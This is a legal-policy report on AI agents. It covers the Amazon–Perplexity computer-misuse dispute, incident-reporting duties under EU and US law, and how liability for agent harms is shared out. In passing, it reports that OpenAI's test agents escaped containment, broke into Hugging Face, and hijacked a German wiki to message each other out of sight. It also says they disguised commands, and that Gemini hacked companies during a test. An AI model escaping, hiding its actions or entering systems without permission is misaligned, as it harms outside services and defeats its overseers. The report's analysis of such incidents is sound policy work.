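Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether a website can use computer-misuse law to keep out an agent sent by one of its customers. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

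Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer misuse, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whatever the account holders had agreed to, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

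The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that Perplexity does not "access" Amazon's computers, but that the user does, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The tool sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's account quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

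Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's warning that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling makes computer-misuse law harder to use against an agent that a customer has authorised. The court did not order Amazon to let the assistant in, so Amazon can still try to block it technically. The court also limited its decision to the facts of the case and set no general rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*.

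Those facts differ from the paper towel case because Comet works through a browser on the user's own computer, whereas the purchasing agent's orders come from the platform's server. The supplier could therefore argue that the platform is accessing its system. However, the agent uses a token that the supplier issued for this purpose, so the supplier would have a much better case if it cancelled the token and the platform then found another way in.

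Injunctions can also take too long to get. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon waited about four months for one, which the Ninth Circuit then suspended while considering the appeal. Courts can act faster in an emergency, but the supplier would still need to gather evidence and brief a lawyer while the orders kept arriving.

### Why the supplier may not strike back

Computer-misuse law applies more clearly to break-ins than to unwanted shopping. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, to win a claim like Amazon's, a company must prove that the intruder intentionally accessed its systems without authorisation and obtained information, and that there was a loss. OpenAI's agents plainly had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Intention would be harder to prove, because OpenAI meant the agents to stay offline.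 A successful claim or prosecution could punish the operator or support an injunction, but it would not by itself stop the agent.

The CFAA restricts the victim too. If the supplier's engineers used a flaw in the platform's server to shut down the purchasing agent, they would be accessing someone else's computer without authorisation, and the Act has no general exception for self-defence. It also prohibits deliberately damaging another's computer by sending it code or commands. The supplier may answer each order with an error message asking the agent to stop, but a reply designed to make the agent delete its own files could break the law.

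This restriction also has practical reasons. The machine that appears to be attacking may belong to another victim, such as Modal's customer in the July attack. If Hugging Face had wrecked that customer's application, it would have harmed an innocent business, and the agents could have continued from elsewhere. The supplier also cannot see from outside what else a sudden shutdown would interrupt.

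The supplier can lawfully ask the platform, the cloud company or the police to act on the server. With the owner's permission, the supplier could also help stop the agent there, because its access would then be authorised.

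## Who must notify whom, and how quickly?

The companies that can stop the purchasing agent may not know about the duplicate orders, and none of the main reporting laws requires anyone to tell them. Legal reporting duties mostly run from a company to a public authority, or between companies that already do business together. They usually apply after a serious injury, a security breach or a loss of personal data, and duplicate orders of paper towels don't fall into any of these categories.

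In the table, the GDPR is the EU's data protection law. NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, such as energy and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software. CIRCIA is a US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

| Law | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system tells distributors and deployers, and the authority if the system is dangerous | System breaches the Act | No number of days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
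| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system tells the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Serious incident | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells the market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
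| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same provider tells the AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | August 2025, for companies that sign |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | May 2018 |
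| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation tells the people affected | Breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay | May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered company tells a national response team or authority | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month for a final report | October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer tells a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and also its users | Exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
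| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developer tells the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure company tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | When CISA's final rule takes effect |

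A "serious incident" under the AI Act must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

### Between deployers and providers

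Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first. Hennis explains that the provider is the one able to investigate the system. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must itself report to the authority under Article 73. A deployer that suspends a system because it looks dangerous must also notify the provider or distributor and the authority, even if no serious incident has occurred yet.

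Article 20 covers warnings in the opposite direction, from the platform to its customers. Suppose the retailer buys a recruitment agent from the platform and finds that it rejects every applicant over fifty. The retailer would report this to the platform. If the fault breached the Act, the platform would have to inform its other customers, who could then stop using the agent.

This exchange is the most useful one in the Act for containment because it reaches companies that can stop using the system. But neither article mentions the underlying model's supplier. If the fault lay in the model, other platforms using it might learn of the fault only through a contractual notice or the press.

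Similarly, the GDPR requires a company that handles personal data for another company to tell the other company about a breach without undue delay.

### From companies to authorities

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The outer limits in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page and run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so in an ordinary case it could act as late as 22 days after the company learned of the incident.

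The provider must inform the authority before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This shouldn't prevent an emergency halt. But an engineer who changes the agent's instructions to find the fault might destroy evidence, so it would be safer to pause the agent and save a copy first.

The start date of this duty is not entirely clear. Article 73 is outside the chapter whose duties the Digital Omnibus postponed, and the Act's general starting date has passed. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Hennis treats all high-risk reporting as not yet in force.

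The European Commission had until August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73 and published a draft that September. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes one agent and one failure. An authority following the draft could miss harm that builds up as several companies' agents react to each other, because no single action is serious enough to report.

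Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office under Article 55. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, which could be well after the harm. The five-day category is the most relevant to agents that break into other companies' systems, since the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Commission guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidelines are not binding.

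Europe's general security laws mostly require the victim, or the maker of the flawed product, to report. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that NIS2's deadlines are the same whether a person or an AI carried out the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act may be less clear, because it defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, and an agent that nobody told to attack may not count as a malicious actor. A cautious manufacturer would report anyway, because the flaw is just as dangerous.

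Fischer and Presta observe that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped a test. CIRCIA's duties fall on the infrastructure company that suffers the incident, and they depend on a final rule that CISA had postponed to 2026. A 2023 federal securities rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule also applies to the company whose own systems are affected.

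The three state laws in the table apply to AI developers, but they set a high threshold for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's emergency office must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so an affected service could file a report itself if it knew that an advanced AI model was responsible.

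### Duties to tell the people harmed

Only a few of these laws require a company to warn anyone outside government and its own supply chain. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must tell people when a breach is likely to put them at high risk, but it may make a public announcement instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. That exception could matter for the ChatGPT images that OpenAI's agents posted online, because the people the images came from are hard to trace. Every US state also requires companies to notify residents when certain kinds of personal information leak.

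NIS2 requires a covered company, where appropriate, to tell its customers about a significant incident likely to disrupt the service they receive. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to tell affected users about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and about anything they can do to protect themselves.

In each case, the company must warn people whose data it holds, whom it serves or to whom it sold a product. The supplier has no such connection with the platform or the model provider, so neither has a general duty under these laws to tell the supplier about the harm.

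### Applying the duties to the paper towel orders

The purchasing agent is not a high-risk system, so Articles 20, 26(5) and 73 do not apply. The model provider might have to report under Article 55, but surplus paper towels are very unlikely to count as serious harm to property. No personal data has leaked. The platform's software misreads confirmations, but this fault has not given an attacker a way in, so it would not normally trigger the Cyber Resilience Act. The American state laws are even less likely to cover the incident.

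The supplier could receive 800 unwanted orders without any of these laws requiring a report. To be notified, it would have to rely on its contract with the retailer or on someone's goodwill.

Small changes to the example would make some of the laws apply, though this would seldom help the supplier. If the agent also sent the retailer's staff records to the wrong company, the platform would have to tell the retailer, and the retailer would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the orders knocked out the supplier's computers for a day, and NIS2 covered the supplier, the supplier would have to report the incident to the authorities without being able to identify the agent. The companies that could identify it would have no matching duty to report.

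Even the shortest fixed deadline, 24 hours, would do little to contain a loop that places ten orders a minute, because somebody has to hear about it within minutes to stop the agent. Fixed deadlines give authorities time to investigate and warn others.

### Which reports about the Hugging Face attack were mandatory?

Much of the notification after July's attack seems to have been voluntary. The next table applies the laws above to the main notices.

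| Notice | Legal position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face to the police | Voluntary |
| Hugging Face to data protection authorities and people affected | Mandatory if the breach exposed personal data and met the risk thresholds |
| OpenAI to JFrog, about flaws in Artifactory | Voluntary |
| OpenAI to Hugging Face | Voluntary |
| OpenAI to the EU's AI Office | Disputed |
| OpenAI to California | Probably not required |

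Hugging Face's position was the most conventional. It is based in the United States, but the GDPR can cover foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. HSF Kramer notes that the 72 hours run from when a company becomes aware of a breach, not from when it finishes investigating. When Hugging Face published its notice, it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data, and it promised to contact them as required. If it already knew that personal data was involved, it could not wait for a full count before notifying the authority.

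The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began two months after the attack, so a manufacturer such as JFrog that learned of a similar exploited flaw today would have 24 hours to send a warning.

Sources disagree most about OpenAI's duty to the AI Office. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to models already on it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the question unresolved, since the attack caused no death, infrastructure failure or other outcome that clearly fits the Act's definition.

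Küsters's argument is strongest for the unreleased model that led the attack and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI said also took part and which was not just an internal research model. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be sealed. The Act's wording does not settle the question, though it would be odd if a company's failure to contain a test excused it from reporting what happened outside.

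OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but that does not show that it had to. The Code of Practice states that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company can report a doubtful case without conceding that the law covers it.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, reports that the EU AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both of them requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, described this as the start of enforcement. The Office evidently believes it is entitled to ask about incidents in testing, though a company could still challenge this.

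In California, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it fitted the category for deceptive models. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had disguised some commands, which strengthens the case for deception. The law's exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception may not apply, because the evaluation was not designed to produce a real attack. The hardest part to prove is a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since the attack caused no physical injury and limited financial loss.

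### The wiki and RubyGems

Two less harmful incidents show how much the threshold leaves to the company's judgement. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, mainly to communicate with each other. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not disclose the date, so it is impossible to judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

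Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Both accounts seem to draw on what the Commission told reporters early that month, so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that the company filed a report but doubts that the law required it, because nobody died and no infrastructure failed.

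The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident but had received no formal report.

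Outside researchers also discovered the agents on the wiki, and a company can't report activity it hasn't noticed. The owners of a wiki or registry may see the activity first, but the AI Act gives them no role in reporting it.

### The case for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena argue that the American laws require the wrong information at the wrong time. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen before it can tell whether an incident must be reported, but reports are supposed to help answer those questions. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security, even before anyone is harmed. They would also extend reporting further into companies' internal use of unreleased models, because those are often more capable than public models and may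 run with fewer safeguards.

Existing state laws require incident reports to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also want reports to include how long the developer took to detect and mitigate the incident, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it told the parties affected. These details would make it much easier to compare companies' responses and find out where warnings were delayed.

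Leaving disclosure to companies has produced long delays. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the breach of an Australian government health portal. It acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

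In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang object that New York's law applies to the wrong companies. It covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, but an agent can be dangerous because of its autonomy and the tools it can use. The developer of an open-weight model may also never learn how others use it. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices. They would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and collect reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy it.

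That proposal comes closest to covering the purchasing agent, because the platform and the retailer could both have to report. If twenty retailers sent similar reports to an authority, it might recognise a fault in the platform's software that each retailer had treated as a one-off.

Reporting near misses could be useful for the same reason. Signatories to the Code of Practice are already supposed to consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, as Hennis points out, but the Code's reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. An alert at OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would have been a good candidate for a near-miss report. Küsters suggests aviation as a model because its independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal service.

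### Objections to wider reporting

A low reporting threshold could make the important reports hard to find. Anthropic's search of its past tests flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found only four serious incidents. No regulator could read millions of reports, so companies would have to filter most of them, and authorities would again depend on the companies' judgement. A single attack can also trigger several reporting deadlines at once, under data protection, cybersecurity and AI laws, while the same few people are trying to stop the attack.

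Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting takes time away from containment. They would keep rapid deadlines for the most serious incidents and let companies report most others periodically, sometimes anonymously and in aggregate. If a full report would interfere with the response, a company could send a brief notice first and add the details later. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the periodic reports don't come months after a victim could have used the information.

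Early reports may also be wrong or dangerous. In its first notice, for example, Hugging Face mistook hundreds of agents for one. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw could help other attackers exploit it. These are good reasons to keep early notices confidential and allow corrections, but they don't justify keeping a victim uninformed, because the victim needs to know which of its systems to check long before anyone can explain the whole attack.

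Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to what a risk assessment uncovers, a company can avoid it by assessing less. They suggest minimum standards for those assessments. Matias and Zhang think that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also point out that there are no agreed standards for describing or investigating AI incidents, so even honest reports may be hard to compare.

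The recipient may also be unable to act, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no power to halt a model. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal assessments, so important information could stay with an agency that lacks both the expertise and the authority to use it. They propose passing reports on to the federal government and to companies exposed to the same weakness. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

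A duty to notify the affected service directly would avoid several of these problems. The supplier would hear only about harm to its own systems, the notice could stay private, and the supplier could block the account at once. The notice need only contain a session ID, the time the trouble began and a telephone number. Companies might hesitate to send one for fear of admitting fault, so the law would need a rule like the one in the Code of Practice. The platform still couldn't send a notice until someone there realised that its agent was causing harm, and in the paper towel case the supplier would probably realise first.

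## Does liability fall on the party able to contain the harm?

Liability sometimes falls on the party that could have contained the harm, but no general rule requires this. Courts ask who was careless, whose product was defective or on whose behalf the agent acted. The power to halt an agent matters mainly as evidence on those questions. A business that loses only money, like the paper towel supplier, may be unable to recover it from anyone but its own customer.

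### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. American negligence law contains a similar idea. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke adrift, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

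Before the paper towel incident, the platform can probably avoid the loss most cheaply. Suppose a software check that costs $2,000 a year could prevent duplicate orders, and that without it there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a $40,000 loss. The expected loss is $4,000 a year, so the check is worth buying. The model provider would have to look for the same fault among thousands of customers' programs, and the supplier can't inspect the platform's software.

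The answer changes once the loop is running. If 800 duplicates cost the supplier $40,000, each duplicate costs $50 and each minute of delay in stopping the loop costs $500. At minute 20, only the supplier knows about the problem, and it may be able to block the credential within two minutes. An hour after the halt, the remaining loss depends on whether the warehouse holds back its lorries and how quickly the retailer can identify the orders it wanted.

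If the platform always had to pay in full, the supplier could let the orders pile up at no cost to itself, and if the supplier always bore the loss, the platform would have little reason to repair its software. Courts can avoid both problems by dividing the loss. California's basic negligence rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of AB 316, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured party's own carelessness contributed. A supplier that could have blocked the credential at minute 22 but waited until minute 80 might have to bear the $29,000 cost of the last 580 orders. It would have a good defense if the block would also have shut out the retailer's human buyers.

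In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) sets out a liability framework meant to maximise economic and social benefits and concludes that AI largely fits traditional tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds that Herbosch sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. Many agents could count as complex systems, since several companies often build and run one together.

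### What a claimant without a contract has to prove

The table shows the main thing an outsider like the supplier would need to establish against each company.

| Claim | Against the deployer | Against the agent platform | Against the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It set careless limits or supervised the agent badly | It built, tested or monitored the agent carelessly | It tested, released or monitored the model carelessly, and this contributed to the harm |
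| Agency law | The agent acted for the deployer, within its real or apparent authority | The agent acted for the platform | The agent acted for the model provider |
| Product liability | It substantially modified the agent; otherwise there is usually no claim | The agent was defective | The model was defective and made the agent defective |
| Computer misuse | It intentionally entered a system without permission | The same, for the platform's own conduct | The same, for the model provider's own conduct |

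Negligence is the most flexible of these claims. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo predicts that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligent testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while companies are still working out what reasonable practice is. Industry and government guidance could help define it. For example, Singapore's framework suggests an alert for repeated tool calls, so a claimant could ask why the platform had none.

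The supplier's larger problem is that its extra handling and transport costs are probably purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. American and English courts generally refuse negligence claims between strangers for such losses. If the agent had instead changed the settings of the supplier's freezers and spoiled its stock, the supplier would have a much better claim.

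Under agency law, someone who appoints another to act for them can be bound by that agent's dealings and liable for its wrongs. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the result for a consumer's AI agent to depend on how much authority the consumer delegated and whether the set-up led outsiders to rely on it. By the same reasoning, the retailer is the obvious party to answer for the purchasing agent. The model provider only supplies a service that the agent uses.

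An employer's liability for an employee is hard to extend to AI agents because it normally requires that the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes imposing duties on agents without giving them rights. Gervais and Nay, as described by the law firm Jones Walker, would instead let courts attribute an agent's conduct to a developer, deployer, integrator or user without treating the agent as a legal person. A court would still have to choose among those four, and may choose one that can't stop the agent.

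A computer-misuse claim is the hardest kind to bring over an accident, because the claimant must prove intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also rules out private claims for negligent software design, so a victim can't use it to sue a platform or model provider merely for designing an agent carelessly.

### What changes after a warning

A warning makes several of these claims easier to prove. The company can no longer say that it could not have foreseen the harm, and preventing more of it may take one click. In a computer-misuse case, an operator that lets its agent continue after learning that the agent has no permission will find it harder to call the intrusion accidental.

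The warning matters mainly for the harm that follows it. If the supplier reaches the platform at minute 30 and the platform does nothing until minute 80, the delay accounts for 500 orders, or $25,000. To recover the cost of the first 300 orders, the supplier would still need to show that the platform was careless earlier. It would also have to overcome the rule on purely financial loss, which still applies after a warning.

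The model provider's legal position after a warning is less certain. Common-law courts do not generally require a bystander to rescue a stranger, so the riders who walked past the man on the escalator would be difficult to sue. But a party whose own activity creates a danger normally has to take reasonable care to limit it, and that applies to the retailer and the platform. The provider can argue that it is only a supplier, but it also produces each new instruction, so a court might well expect it to stop once it knows which requests are causing the harm. If it can't separate the retailer's requests from those of the platform's other customers, it may be reasonable for the provider to keep serving all of them.

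### The autonomy defence in California

AB 316, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, stops the retailer, the platform and the model provider from blaming the harm on the AI's autonomy. A letter urging the governor to sign the bill, published by the University of San Diego (2025), described it as "operatively a single sentence" that clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. AB 316 may therefore change the outcome of few cases.

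Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The platform can't argue that the model decided by itself to repeat the orders, but it can argue that the retailer set no purchase limit or that the supplier accepted duplicates for 20 minutes. It could also argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the agent's behaviour, though this comes close to the forbidden defence. That argument would be weak for a retry loop, which is a familiar software fault. It might be stronger for agents that secretly organise a message board, at least the first time this happens.

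The section does not help a victim identify whom to sue. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require infrastructure for tracing agents' actions before harm forces the courts to improvise. An agent's ID and logs would then help people find someone who can end an emergency, and would serve as evidence afterward.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Some victims in the European Union will soon be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). A software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so it can bring an agent already on sale under the new rules.

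The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the company withholds relevant evidence it has to disclose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the link is likely. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

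Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and the Directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates. The platform could therefore be liable for a household shopping agent that worked perfectly at release but became dangerous when a shop changed its website.

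This kind of control differs from the power to stop an agent. A company that sells an open-weight model may be able to issue a correction but can't stop the copies its customers run. It has some protection from liability if an owner fails to install a safety update, and free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. But a cloud company that could switch off the agent's server may not be the manufacturer of anything defective.

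Only natural persons (individuals) have a right to compensation, and this is the biggest limit for affected services. The table shows how the Directive's categories of damage apply to losses an agent might cause, assuming the claimant can prove a defect.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent that controls a household device injures someone | Yes |
| It destroys a person's laptop, used for both work and leisure | Yes |
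| It deletes family photographs, and recovering them costs money | Yes |
| It deletes a company's stock records | No |
| It causes the paper towel supplier's handling and transport costs | No |
| It leaks someone's private images, with no other damage | No, though data protection law may provide a claim |

If a defective model makes an agent defective, the Directive allows the victim to claim the full amount of any covered losses from either the platform or the model provider. The provider is not liable if the platform's design or instructions caused the defect. Neither company can limit the victim's claim by contract, and a hacker's involvement does not reduce what they owe. But a company is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service, so a person harmed by an internal test like OpenAI's in July could have difficulty claiming under these rules.

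Businesses harmed by an AI agent must rely mainly on national law. A proposed separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such legislation after the recent agent incidents and discusses the legal gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

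### Who should answer first?

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential liability gaps remain, especially for AI model developers. The claims above fit that view. A model developer can often point to the platform's software or the deployer's instructions as the immediate cause, even if its model made the harm more likely.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues that the developer should answer later for harm because it is distant from it. The paper uses Promise Theory, a way of analysing cooperation between independent actors, in which no actor can make a promise on another's behalf. Whoever receives a service is therefore responsible for deciding whether to rely on it. Since the agent's program determines whether the model's output is acted on, the agent's builder or owner must protect users and clean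 up harm to outsiders, while the user has final responsibility for choosing to use the system. Negligent policies elsewhere could change how responsibility is divided.

This works well for the paper towel loop, in which the model responded sensibly to a false report of failure. But a customer's choice to rely on a service means little if the customer lacks the information to judge it, and the retailer can't see how the platform reads confirmations. The principle also assigns responsibility too broadly. The supplier receives the agent's requests, and Burgess holds the receiving tool responsible for allowing access. Taken literally, that would put part of the blame on Hugging Face for letting OpenAI's agents in.

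Zhang and Xu would instead assign responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. In their table, the agent's provider, here the platform, is responsible for unsafe automation under its control and for ignoring rate limits or a withdrawal of permission. The account holder, here the retailer, is responsible for deliberate misuse or for knowingly overriding warnings. A service that the agent uses is responsible for negligent basic security and for arbitrarily excluding certified agents. They offer this as a possible allocation, since their economic model doesn't produce a single liability rule.

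If a retailer carelessly sets no purchase limit, Burgess would hold it responsible for relying on the agent, but under Zhang and Xu's table it would largely avoid liability. It would be fairer to divide the loss between the platform, for its faulty software, and the retailer, for the missing limit. The table also has no row for the model provider, so it does not close the gap that Rossini identifies.

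Vehicle law offers a precedent for shifting responsibility along with control. According to a policy brief from interface, British law protects the user of a self-driving car from liability when the user has no effective control, and holds the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how the car drives. The brief proposes classifying AI agents by autonomy to help courts and insurers assign responsibility in a similar way. A court would also need to know who held the agent's credentials and ran its program, because an agent's autonomy does not show which company could have stopped it.

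### Does the power to halt invite claims?

If liability depended only on the power to halt an agent, a company could protect itself by giving up that power. A platform might leave out a stop button for individual sessions, and a model provider might avoid looking for signs of harm. Ramakrishnan warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to check that companies investigate properly.

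Under American law, a company that volunteers to protect others may also be liable if it does so carelessly, even if it had no duty to protect them. A model provider's lawyers might therefore advise it against promising to watch for runaway agents.

Courts can reduce this problem by asking whether a company should have had the power to halt the agent, as well as whether it used any power it had. A platform that sells a purchasing agent nobody can stop may be negligent for that reason alone. In the EU, courts must presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer left out a legally required safety function meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Likewise, a company that gives outsiders no way to report harm should not benefit from having received no warning.

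A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a simpler rule under which whoever runs a model is responsible for its actions. If Google ran another company's open-weight model on its own machines, Google would pay. Liability would then fall on a party with one important power to stop the agent, and that party would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But in the paper towel case, the model provider would pay for a fault in the platform's software that it could neither see nor repair. The rule makes more sense when the harm comes from the model's own behavior, such as breaking into a system unprompted.

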